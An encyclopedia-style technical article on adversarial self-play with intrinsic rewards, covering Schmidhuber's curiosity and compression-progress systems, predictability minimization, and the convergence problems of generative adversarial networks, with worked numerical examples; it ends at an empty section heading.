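# Adversarial self-play and intrinsic rewards: training a generator against a predictor

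## The basic scheme: two learners with opposed goals

Adversarial self-play with intrinsic rewards is a family of machine-learning methods in which two learning programs train each other. One program, the generator, produces something such as an image, a maze, a maths problem, or a sequence of moves in a video game. The other, the predictor, has to predict or handle what the generator produced. The generator earns a reward when the predictor does badly on its output. The predictor trains on that output until it does well, so the generator has to produce something new to keep earning rewards. In principle, nobody needs to label data or plan a curriculum, because the predictor's current mistakes determine what it sees next.

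In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early neural-network version in which one network chose an agent's actions and another predicted their effects. Researchers have rebuilt the idea many times since, often under other names, to generate images, explore video games, make robot controllers more robust and, most recently, train language models on machine-generated problems.

### How the two learners train

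Both learners are usually neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The standard way to adjust them is gradient descent. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then changes them all slightly in those directions. After enough repetitions, the loss usually falls.

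This works only when the loss is differentiable with respect to the parameters. Reinforcement learning handles cases where it isn't. An agent takes actions, its environment returns a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that came before high rewards more likely. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) says the usual goal is to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

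In most of these schemes, the predictor trains by gradient descent if its task is actually prediction, and the generator trains by reinforcement learning because something that can't be differentiated, such as a game engine, stands between its output and its reward. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), is a clear example. The generator writes short computer programs, a simulated machine runs them, and the predictor guesses the resulting bytes one after another. The predictor takes a gradient step on the bytes, and the generator takes a reinforcement-learning step on the programs. In image generation, however, the generator's picture goes straight into the predictor. There, according to Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, the gradient can run from the predictor's error back into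 the generator.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the task, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward comes from the learners' own state, for example the size of the predictor's latest error. Aubret and colleagues characterise a task reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. A reward for prediction error does depend on it, so the same room in a video game can earn a large reward on the first visit and none on the hundredth. Many systems use a weighted sum of the two, $r = \alpha r_{\text{int}} + \beta r_{\text{ext}}$.

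In self-play, a model trains against an opponent or task-setter that is also learning and improves alongside it, often a copy of the same model. The method became famous through board games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing itself, without any human games, and after three days it beat an earlier champion version by 100 games to 0. The rules of Go determine who won, but the schemes here often have no such rule and use the predictor's success or failure as the score. A single network can also play both roles. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model this way, with one prompt for posing problems and another for answering them.

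### The game: zero-sum, minimax, equilibrium

Write $L(G,P)$ for the predictor's average loss when generator $G$ supplies the material and predictor $P$ has to deal with it. The objective common to the classic schemes is

$$\min_P \; \max_G \; L(G,P).$$

The predictor adjusts its parameters to lower $L$, and the generator adjusts its own to raise it. This game is zero-sum, since whatever one player gains, the other loses. The formula is a minimax problem because the predictor, on the outside, looks for parameters that minimize the largest $L$ the generator could produce. In practice, neither player solves its half of the problem. They both take small steps, in turn or at the same time, against an opponent that is also changing.

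A pair of strategies $(G^*, P^*)$ is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing alone, that is, if $L(G,P^*) \le L(G^*,P^*) \le L(G^*,P)$ for every alternative $G$ and $P$. This condition is usually too strong for neural networks, and *Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) uses a local version, which requires only that small changes make a player worse off.

A simple guessing game shows what an equilibrium looks like and why opposition alone is not enough. The generator emits a 0 or a 1, and the predictor assigns a probability to each beforehand. The predictor's loss, in bits, is $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. The loss is 0 bits if the predictor was certain of the right symbol, 1 bit if it gave both symbols equal probability, and more than 1 bit if it favored the wrong one.

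Suppose the generator emits a 1 nine times in ten. The predictor trains until it gives 1s a probability of 0.9, and its average loss falls to about 0.47 bits. Now the generator does better by emitting 0s, since each one gives this predictor a loss of $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 bits, and the predictor has to adjust again. The only stable pair of strategies is a generator that tosses a fair coin and a predictor that assigns each bit a probability of one half, which gives a loss of exactly 1 bit. The generator can't raise this loss by emitting different bits, and any other prediction would increase the predictor's average loss.

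If the generator can emit anything, its best move is to emit noise, from which the predictor learns nothing. This is a valid equilibrium, but it is useless for training. To be useful, the game needs either limits on what the generator can produce or a different reward. Schmidhuber explains that image generation has such a limit built in, because the predictor must judge whether a given picture belongs to a set of real ones, and the answer for any one picture is fixed.

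Few working systems are exactly zero-sum. Balduzzi and colleagues class image-generating pairs as zero-sum or nearly so. They call a well-known curiosity method for video games nearly but not exactly zero-sum, because its two modules share some parameters and so cannot be fully opposed. A slightly larger example shows why other schemes deliberately give up the zero-sum form.

### A constant, a coin and a pattern

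In a simple example, the generator can choose from three sources. The constant always emits 0, which the predictor already predicts correctly. The coin emits 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The pattern follows a fixed rule, such as repeating 0, 1, 1, that the predictor has not seen but can learn. Each time the generator picks a source, the predictor first predicts the output and then trains on it.

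| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: error in bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin: error in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern: error in bits | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pattern: fall in error by the next visit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

An error reward scores the generator by the predictor's current error. In the language-model experiments of Pu and colleagues, this reward is one minus the rate at which the solver gets a problem right. On the first visit, the coin and the pattern each give a reward of 1 bit. On the second, the pattern gives 0.6 and the coin still gives 1. Over five visits the rewards total 5 bits for the coin and only 2 for the pattern, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares the two settles on the coin, and the predictor keeps getting data it can learn nothing from. Researchers call this the noisy-TV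 problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen full of static, and they have since reproduced it in video games.

Schmidhuber's 1990 reward failed because it assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) calls the reward optimistic for this reason. The assumption is false for the coin, and also for anything too hard for the particular predictor to learn. The paper's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a very short program can compute but a simple statistical learner cannot tell from random digits.

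This problem still arises. Cowsik and colleagues first considered a reward for difficulty, as in earlier self-play work, but abandoned it because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by mixing random bytes into an otherwise regular sequence.

A progress reward, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, pays for the improvement and ignores the level. If $\ell_t(x)$ is the predictor's loss on material $x$ before training on it and $\ell_{t+1}(x)$ the loss afterwards, the two rewards are

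$$r_{\text{error}} = \ell_t(x), \qquad r_{\text{progress}} = \ell_t(x) - \ell_{t+1}(x).$$

The reward is now zero for both the constant and the coin, because there is nothing left to learn about the constant and there was never anything to learn about the coin. The 2008 essay makes the same point with an agent that sits in a dark room and an agent that faces white noise. Both inputs are boring in Schmidhuber's sense, although they are opposite extremes by the usual measure of information. The reward for the pattern is 0.4, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and zero after that.

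Those four rewards add up to 1.0, the predictor's starting error. Each reward is the difference between successive errors, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total is the starting error minus the final one. A pattern therefore offers a fixed total reward, which runs out as the predictor learns it.

The generator and predictor are opponents when the generator is rewarded for the predictor's errors. If the generator is instead rewarded for the predictor's progress, it gets the most reward when the predictor learns the most, which makes it more like a teacher than an opponent. It still has to keep finding material that the predictor has not mastered.

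The progress reward is clearly better here, but researchers still use error, mostly because it is easy to measure. Progress needs a second measurement after training, and the difference depends on how much the predictor trained in between and how well that training worked. Aubret and colleagues judge progress hard to compute in complex environments for this reason, and when they compared published curiosity methods on a standard hard video game, they found no scores for the progress-based ones. Progress also has no agreed formula, and *The Curious U*, a 2025 review of theories of curiosity, identifies several distinct algorithms that could all count as learning progress.

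Forgetting is another problem, which the toy example doesn't show. Suppose there were two patterns, and training the predictor on either one partly erased what it had learned about the other. A generator could then alternate between them and be rewarded repeatedly for the same progress, because improvement would be measured only on the current pattern. The framework in Schmidhuber's 2008 essay prevents this by storing the entire history and rewarding the bits saved across all of it, so forgetting reduces the reward. Schmidhuber concedes that repeatedly evaluating the predictor on the whole history takes a lot of computation.

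### Exhaustion, cycling and collapse

After the fifth visit to the pattern, the predictor can learn nothing more from any source in the example. This state is exhaustion, in which the generator can produce nothing that is both new to the predictor and learnable by it. With a generator that had a wider range, or a predictor that could learn harder rules, learning could continue. A progress reward makes exhaustion visible because the generator stops earning reward. Under an error reward, the generator still earns 1 bit per visit to the coin, so its reward curve shows no sign of a problem. In one of the stable runs of Pu and colleagues, fewer than 1 percent of the problems that the model wrote late in training still qualified for use, and learning levelled off.

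In the guessing game, the two learners can cycle instead of settling at the equilibrium. The generator emits mostly 1s and the predictor adapts. The generator then switches to 0s, and the predictor adapts again, losing what it had learned about the 1s. Each player keeps improving against the other's latest move, but neither makes lasting progress. Learners that follow gradients are prone to cycling even in very small games. In the minimal two-parameter example of Balduzzi and colleagues, they spiral into the equilibrium, but in less favourable games they may never reach it.

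The word collapse covers two failures in this literature. In generator collapse, called mode collapse in image generation, the generator narrows to a few kinds of output, like a face generator that draws the same dozen faces. In training collapse, the trained system's measured performance falls below where it started. Pu and colleagues report a severe case of training collapse. Before self-play, their language model correctly predicted the output of short Python programs about 14 percent of the time. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, it reached 67 to 71 percent. Without the filter, it fell below 1 percent under all four combinations of rewards they tried. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), an overview of the field, treats collapse as the default outcome for language-model self-play when either the filter or the link to outside truth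 fails.

The loss inside the game doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. If $L$ falls, the predictor may have improved, or the generator may have got worse at finding the predictor's weak spots. A steady $L$ is as consistent with the coin as with two players that are both improving. To find out what the predictor has learned, experimenters need a test that the generator doesn't influence.

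### Why build such systems at all

The oldest reason for using an intrinsic reward is exploration. Some tasks give a reward only after a long and exact sequence of actions, and an agent that starts out acting more or less at random never finds it. The usual example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which the player moves between rooms, picks up keys and torches, and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. Aubret and colleagues report that a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent scores close to zero there. An intrinsic reward gives such an agent a reason, in the meantime, to seek out places whose behaviour it cannot yet predict.

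Another reason is robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that someone has picked to be difficult. The usual recipe lets an adversary alter every training example $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$ before the network sees it, and Balduzzi and colleagues write it as

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in B_\epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_w$ is the network with parameters $w$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $B_\epsilon$ is the set of permitted alterations. The bound $\epsilon$ does the job of keeping the adversary away from the coin. With no bound it could replace a picture of a cat with static and score a cheap win, whereas a small enough alteration leaves the cat a cat, and the right answer is still there to learn. An error reward also makes more sense here than it does for exploration. People who want robustness care about the worst case for its own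 sake. An explorer's prediction error is only a stand-in for something else, namely places worth visiting.

The newest reason for using this scheme is a shortage of training material. Language models learn from text and exercises that people wrote, and only a finite number of those exercises have checkable answers. A generator that writes its own exercises has no such limit in principle, though it may well run out of new ones in practice. Cowsik and colleagues start both networks from random parameters and use no human data for training. The predictor's error on ordinary text, images and audio still falls steadily as they use more computation. This shows that such learning is possible, but their models are tiny, with under 25 million parameters, so it's unclear how far the improvement would continue in larger ones.

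### What the papers call the two roles

Nearly every branch of this literature has its own vocabulary. "Generator" and "predictor" here stand for all of the following pairs.

| Setting | Generator | Predictor | What the generator produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious agents | controller | world model | actions |
| Image generation | generator | discriminator | images |
| Asymmetric self-play | Alice | Bob | tasks to repeat or undo |
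| Environment design, robot control | adversary | protagonist | mazes, disturbing forces |
| Safety training of language models | attacker | defender | harmful or misleading prompts |
| Problem-writing language models | challenger or proposer | solver | maths and coding problems |
| Pretraining on programs | generator | learner | programs that output bytes |

"Predictor" describes some of these learners only loosely. Bob, the protagonist, the defender and the solver act or answer rather than forecast, so their loss is a failure rate, while a world model's loss is a prediction error. A forecaster can always encounter pure noise, such as the coin, and the equivalent for a solver is a maze with no exit or a problem with no correct answer, which it will fail every time however much it trains.

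## The first version: a controller rewarded for its world model's errors

In Schmidhuber's 1990 system, the generator and the predictor belong to a single agent. The generator is a controller, C, which chooses the agent's actions. The predictor is a world model, M, which forecasts what the agent will sense next. C earns a reward when M's forecast is wrong. C and M are both recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier activity back into themselves and so keep some memory of past events.

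Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, set out the machinery for ordinary goals first, without any curiosity. Each time step has four parts:

1. C computes its actions from its latest inputs and its memory.
2. The agent carries out the actions, the environment changes, and C receives new inputs.
3. M predicts those new inputs from C's previous inputs and its actions, without access to the new ones.
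4. The training program compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts M to shrink the difference. It then adjusts C to bring certain special inputs closer to fixed targets.

The special inputs carry reward and pain. A pain input always has a target of zero, so C learns to avoid whatever activates it.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) implements curiosity by adding one output unit to the world model M. The unit learns to predict the size of M's own error, and the controller C's goal is to increase the unit's activation. As M learns a situation, its error there falls and so does the unit's activation, so C shifts to actions whose results M still predicts poorly. Schmidhuber calls this loss of reward boredom.

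Schmidhuber describes the game as exactly zero-sum when there is no outside reward. This was only approximately true in the 1990 implementation, because the controller C was trained to increase the world model M's forecast of M's own error, which could differ from the actual error.

### How the gradient gets from M back to C

To train C by gradient descent, the program has to work out how a slightly different action would have changed the outcome. The environment can't supply this because it isn't differentiable, but M is, and C's action $a$ is one of its inputs. If $\hat e$ is the error that M predicts for itself and $\theta_C$ are C's parameters, the chain rule gives

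$$\frac{\partial \hat e}{\partial \theta_C} = \frac{\partial \hat e}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_C}.$$

The program gets the first factor by working backwards through M, and the second by continuing backwards through C. M's parameters stay fixed during this pass, because otherwise the program could raise the predicted error by altering M instead of finding a better action. In Schmidhuber's phrase, M is there to "make the world differentiable". Because earlier actions also affect later inputs, the calculation continues back through the sequence, alternating between M and C.

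M doesn't need to be very accurate for this. It is enough if the gradient through M usually points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient (formally, if their inner product tends to be positive). Schmidhuber tested this with a simulated eye that moved over a 512 by 512 pixel scene. The eye had only about 40 inputs, with high resolution in the centre and low resolution at the edges. C had about 30 steps to shift and rotate the eye until its view matched a target. C learned to do this without a teacher supplying the movements, although M's predictions were often wrong.

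Training C and M at the same time was harder, and it did not work with two ordinary deterministic networks. Schmidhuber describes how such a pair can get stuck. If M is wrong about the effects of some actions, C may keep repeating other, useless actions, so M never gets the data that would correct it.

The remedy was to make C's actions partly random. Each output unit became a pair of units, one giving a mean $\mu$ and the other a spread $\sigma$, and the action was

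$$a = \mu + z\sigma,$$

where $z$ is a fresh random number. Once the program has drawn $z$, it is just a known constant, so the gradient still passes through:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial w} + z\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial w}$$

for any parameter $w$ of C. Training can therefore change both C's typical action and how widely its actions vary. C now represents a probability distribution over actions and draws samples from it, which makes it a generative model in today's terms. Schmidhuber points out that feeding random numbers into a deterministic network has the same effect. Modern image generators do exactly that, and the similarity is part of his disputed claim that they are a special case of the 1990 scheme.

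With random outputs, C and M could learn the eye movements together. Afterwards, M predicted well only in the situations that C usually brought about. In all the tests in the 1990 paper, the goal was external, such as finding a target, tracking a moving object or behaving like a simple memory circuit. These tests show that the gradient path worked on small problems, but they are not evidence for the curiosity reward. Schmidhuber left the details of that reward to *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991).

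### 1991: paying for improvement

C keeps earning the error reward from randomness, as in the coin example, and from regularities that M can't learn. Schmidhuber adds that C earns just as much from hard regularities as from easy ones, although an agent would do better to master the easy ones first. The 1991 system therefore rewarded C for M's improvement.

Measuring improvement took a third network, the confidence network, which learned to estimate M's expected error in each situation. After every step, the program trained M and then the confidence network on what had happened, and C received the resulting fall in estimated error:

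$$r_t = \hat e_{\text{before}}(x_t) - \hat e_{\text{after}}(x_t).$$

The reward is negative if the estimate rises. The confidence network learns slowly from many visits, so one lucky guess about a coin toss hardly changes the estimate.

Schmidhuber also proposed a version without the confidence network, in which a network H learns to predict how much each training step will change M's output. C's reward is the absolute value of H's prediction. Suppose M predicts 0.5 for a coin that gives 0 or 1. Training moves the prediction up by, say, 0.05 after a 1 and down by 0.05 after a 0. These changes average to zero, so H learns to predict zero and C gets no reward. If the outcome is always 1, every step moves M's prediction up, and C keeps getting rewards until M has learned the outcome. If the program instead took the absolute value of each change before averaging, C would keep getting a reward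 of 0.05 for the coin forever.

To train the controller, Schmidhuber replaced the gradient through M with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. The agent sometimes takes a random action, so it also gathers data on actions with low estimates.

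The published test used a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Schmidhuber measured M's squared error only on the deterministic reactions, since the random ones were unpredictable. With the improvement reward, this error fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent spent its time in the states where M could still improve.

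This is a good result for the size of the problem, but the comparison is only with random exploration. The paper reports no run with the 1990 error reward, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error. Schmidhuber put further details in a technical report that is hard to obtain. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, an unrefereed reconstruction of the experiment, relies on the conference abstract and later reviews because its makers could not retrieve the report.

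### 1995: paying for information

Squared error is a crude measure in a world that is random but has stable probabilities. A loaded die is unpredictable on any one throw, yet an agent can learn a lot about how it is loaded. In 1995, Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had M estimate the probability of each possible outcome, and paid C for how far an experience shifted the estimates. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_i$ is M's probability for outcome $i$ before the experience and $p'_i$ its probability afterwards, the usual formula for the information gained is

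$$r = \sum_i p'_i \log_2 \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Take a coin and a model that estimates probabilities by counting, starting with an imaginary count of one for each side. Its first estimate is one half for heads and one half for tails. After one toss that lands heads, the counts are 2 and 1, and the estimates are two thirds and one third. The reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

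After 98 tosses that split evenly, the counts are 50 and 50, and another head earns a reward of only about 0.00007 bits, even though the model's prediction error is still 1 bit per toss, as it was at the start.

If the coin in the example is fair, C was rewarded for making the model worse, since the model was right before the first toss and wrong after it. KL divergence is never negative, so it rewards any change in the estimates, whether towards the truth or away from it. This is harmless in the long run with a model that counts, because its estimates settle down, but the estimates of a neural network that forgets may not.

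Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, says that experiments with this version showed advantages over random exploration, but gives no figures. The review also cites a 2005 finding by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti that the same measure explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. This finding supports the measure as a description of what draws people's eyes, but does not show whether it helps a machine explore.

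### 1997: two policies that bet against each other

A model that only counts outcomes misses any regularity that can only be found by computation, such as the one in the digits of π. Measuring progress properly also takes a lot of computing time. The 1997 system addressed both problems by replacing C and M with two equal opponents, which Schmidhuber called the left brain and the right brain. Each was a probability distribution over programs in a general-purpose programming language and could change itself as it learned.

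The two brains jointly designed an experiment, a program with a yes/no result. It could act on the outside world or just run a calculation and check a property of the answer. Each brain could predict the result. If their predictions differed and both accepted the bet, the system ran the experiment, and the loser gave the winner an agreed amount of intrinsic reward. As Schmidhuber explains, each brain also received a small penalty for every computational step.

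Suppose the stake is $b$, each brain's computing charge for the experiment is $c$, and the left brain's prediction is right with probability $p$. The expected rewards are

$$r_{\text{left}} = b(2p-1) - c, \qquad r_{\text{right}} = -b(2p-1) - c.$$

If both brains can predict the result, they make the same prediction and don't bet, so any computation only reduces their reward. If neither can predict it, $p$ is one half, wins and losses cancel out on average, and each brain loses $c$. An experiment is profitable only when one brain has found a regularity that the other has missed. With $b = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and $p = 0.9$, the left brain gains 0.75 per bet on average and the right brain loses 0.85. The right brain can stop its losses by learning the regularity, and the left brain then has to find another.

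This avoids the noisy-TV problem without measuring learning progress, because the opponent's predictions provide the baseline. The bet is zero-sum, although the computing charges make the whole game slightly negative-sum. But if both brains make the same wrong prediction, they have nothing to bet on and the mistake goes undiscovered. The losing brain can also avoid further losses by refusing bets, in which case it learns nothing.

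*Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) presents the game as a way to find predictable summaries of complicated events. An agent that can't forecast every pixel of a scene may still be able to forecast one yes/no fact about it. Schmidhuber's 2010 review mentions several successive stages of development in the experiments, both with and without outside reward, but doesn't give the sizes of the learned programs or compare the system with the 1991 and 1995 versions.

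### Compression progress as a theory of curiosity

Schmidhuber later treated the versions from 1991 on as approximations to a single principle, which he called compression progress. An agent keeps its whole history $h$ of actions and observations. It also has a predictor, which doubles as a compressor, since anything the predictor gets right needn't be stored separately. Let $K(p,h)$ be the number of bits needed to describe the predictor $p$ itself plus the parts of the history that it gets wrong. When learning turns the old predictor into a new one, the reward is the number of bits saved:

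$$r = K(p_{\text{old}},h) - K(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

Counting the length of the predictor's description removes any benefit from memorizing the history. A predictor that contained a copy of the history would make no mistakes, but it would be as long as the history itself. By contrast, if 1,000 symbols repeat 0, 1, 1 and the rule takes 50 bits to state, finding the rule saves about 950 bits.

The reward runs out wherever the agent has already learned, but the controller can still learn from it where to go next. Schmidhuber gives an example in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. Each red box stops giving reward once the agent has learned its pattern. By then, the controller can have learned that unopened red boxes give reward, so it goes on to the next one.

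In his 2008 essay on compression progress, Schmidhuber extends the principle to people. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. A face close to the average of those someone has seen takes few bits to encode, so on this account it is beautiful, though it may not stay interesting for long. He explains jokes, music and scientific discovery in the same way. These are his own interpretations of familiar examples. He claims only that his principles explain them qualitatively, and he doesn't test them against a rival theory.

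None of the early machines computed this reward in full. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, acknowledges that every implementation up to then had made major simplifying assumptions. To his knowledge, no experiment had yet rechecked the predictor against its entire history. The programs measured only recent effects of learning, so they had no protection against forgetting. The 100-state result therefore supports an approximation of compression progress that takes less computation than the full measure.

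Schmidhuber also claims that curiosity helped agents collect outside rewards faster, but his accounts differ on which versions showed this. In his 2006 paper he credits all the earlier work, including the 1990 version, while in his 2010 review he credits only the versions from 1991 onwards. The 1991 conference paper reports only how fast M's error fell. He also concedes that someone can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent perform worse. The case for a curiosity reward depends on how often useful things are also learnable, which experiments in the small worlds of the 1990s could not settle. Researchers later ran a harder test by putting curious agents in whole video games, and in 2026 Cowsik and colleagues returned to a progress reward for a generator that writes programs.

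### Predictability minimization

In 1991 Schmidhuber also applied the opposition between two networks to a task without any actions or exploration, namely finding a good way to describe data. An encoder network turns each input, such as an image, into a short code of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1. A predictor tries to guess each number $y_i$ from all the others, written $y_{-i}$. The predictor trains to reduce its squared error, and the encoder trains to increase it:

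$$\min_{P}\;\max_{E}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - P_i(y_{-i}))^2\big].$$

Suppose the images show a room where the light is on half the time and the door is open half the time, independently of each other. If both numbers in a two-number code represent the light, the predictor can copy one to get the other, and its error is zero. If one represents the light and the other the door, the predictor's best guess for each is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. So the encoder does better by encoding both facts.

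The general argument is similar. The best possible guess for $y_i$ is its average value given the other numbers. With that guess, the error for unit $i$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i) - \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_i \mid y_{-i}]\big).$$

The encoder can increase the first term by making $y_i$ vary as much as possible, which pushes it towards 0 or 1 and makes it informative about the input. It can reduce the second term by making the other numbers useless for guessing $y_i$. If every number is either 0 or 1 and the second term is zero for all of them, the numbers are statistically independent. The probability of a whole code is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, which makes the data's statistics much easier to handle.

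The encoder is supposed to produce output that looks like coin tosses to the predictor. A generator that produced coin tosses was useless for training in the guessing game, but the encoder has no random source of its own, so each apparently random bit still carries information about the input.

According to Schmidhuber, the first experiments were toy problems. About five years later, when computing had become roughly ten times cheaper, simple versions trained on images developed feature detectors like those known from neuroscience. Some responded to a bright spot with a dark surround, others to the reverse, and others to bars at a particular angle. The resemblance is qualitative, and his review gives no measure of how independent the features were. A proof from 1992 describes the encoder's best binary code, but it doesn't guarantee that two networks training against each other by gradient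 descent will find it.

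## Generative adversarial networks and the problem of convergence

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other to generate data, usually images. The generator produces images, and the predictor, which this literature calls the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) named the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. By 2018 GANs were one of the dominant ways to generate images, but users found them hard to train. Their attempts to find out why have produced much of what theorists know about two networks that follow gradients against each other.

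### The 2014 game

The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture $x$ and outputs a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. If $p$ is the distribution of real pictures, the game is

$$\min_G \max_D V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

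The discriminator raises $V$ by giving high probabilities to real pictures and low probabilities to generated ones. The generator affects only the second term, and lowers it by making pictures that the discriminator rates as real. Up to a constant factor, $V$ is the negative of the discriminator's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

The generator never receives a real picture and learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient. In each round, the 2014 algorithm takes $k$ gradient steps on the discriminator and then one on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$ in their experiments because it required the least computation.

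For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces $x$. The discriminator's output for that one picture contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$. The derivative is zero where $p/D = q/(1-D)$, which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Suppose that half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that the generator draws each animal perfectly but draws cats 90 percent of the time. The best discriminator gives a cat picture a probability of 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, of being real, and a dog picture 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The generator can then lower $V$ by drawing more dogs, which brings its mix closer to the real one.

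Putting $D^*$ back into the game shows what the generator is minimizing:

$$V(G,D^*) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint $(p+q)/2$, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. In the example, it is about 0.10 and $V$ is about −1.18. The lowest possible value of $V$ is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39, which the generator reaches only by reproducing the real distribution exactly.

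At that point the discriminator outputs one half for every picture, and its loss is 1 bit per picture, the same as for the fair coin in the guessing game. But here the generator can get there only by matching the data, not by emitting noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks on handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs. To score the digits and faces, they placed a narrow bell curve around each generated sample and calculated how probable a set of unseen real images was under the combined curves. The GAN scored 225 on digits, against 214 for the best of three rival methods, and 2,057 on faces, against 2,110 for the best rival. The researchers warned that this kind of estimate is noisy and works poorly for data with many dimensions, and claimed only that their samples were at least competitive.

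### What the convergence proof assumes

The 2014 paper also contains a proof that training reaches the equilibrium. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that each update changes the distribution $q$ directly. It relies mostly on the last assumption, because the generator's objective is a convex function of $q$. The function is shaped like a bowl, so small enough steps downhill end at the bottom.

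In practice, training changes the generator's parameters rather than $q$ itself. Changing $q$ directly would mean making one particular picture of a dog more likely without altering any other picture, but a single parameter affects a great many pictures at once. The objective is generally not convex in the parameters. The discriminator also doesn't reach its optimum, because optimizing it fully in every round would take too much computation and, with a finite training set, would lead it to memorize the examples.

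Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this gap and relied on the good record of neural networks in practice. Goodfellow (2017) reported in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that there was still no theoretical argument that such games should or should not converge. He wrote that in practice GANs often seemed to oscillate, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling.

### The smallest game that fails

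Goodfellow's tutorial includes an exercise that isolates the problem. One player controls a number $x$ and tries to make $f(x,y)=xy$ small. The other controls $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither player can change the result alone. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

From $(1,0)$ the players move to $(1, 0.1)$ and then to $(0.99, 0.2)$. When the two new values are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, leaving

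$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by 1 percent a step, wherever the players start. If they start at distance 1, their distance is about 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. Each player moves in the right direction given the other's last position, but the other moves at the same time.

Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With step size $h$ the factor is $1+h^2$, so 10,000 steps of 0.01, the same amount of training as 1,000 steps of 0.1, take the players to a distance of about 1.65. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they move in a circle.

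Updating the players in turn also stops the outward drift. If $y$ responds to the new value of $x$ instead of the old one, the quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ stays exactly constant. Starting from $(1,0)$, the players follow a nearly circular ellipse, staying between 0.976 and 1.026 from the origin, so they neither diverge nor converge.

### Why a real GAN can behave the same way

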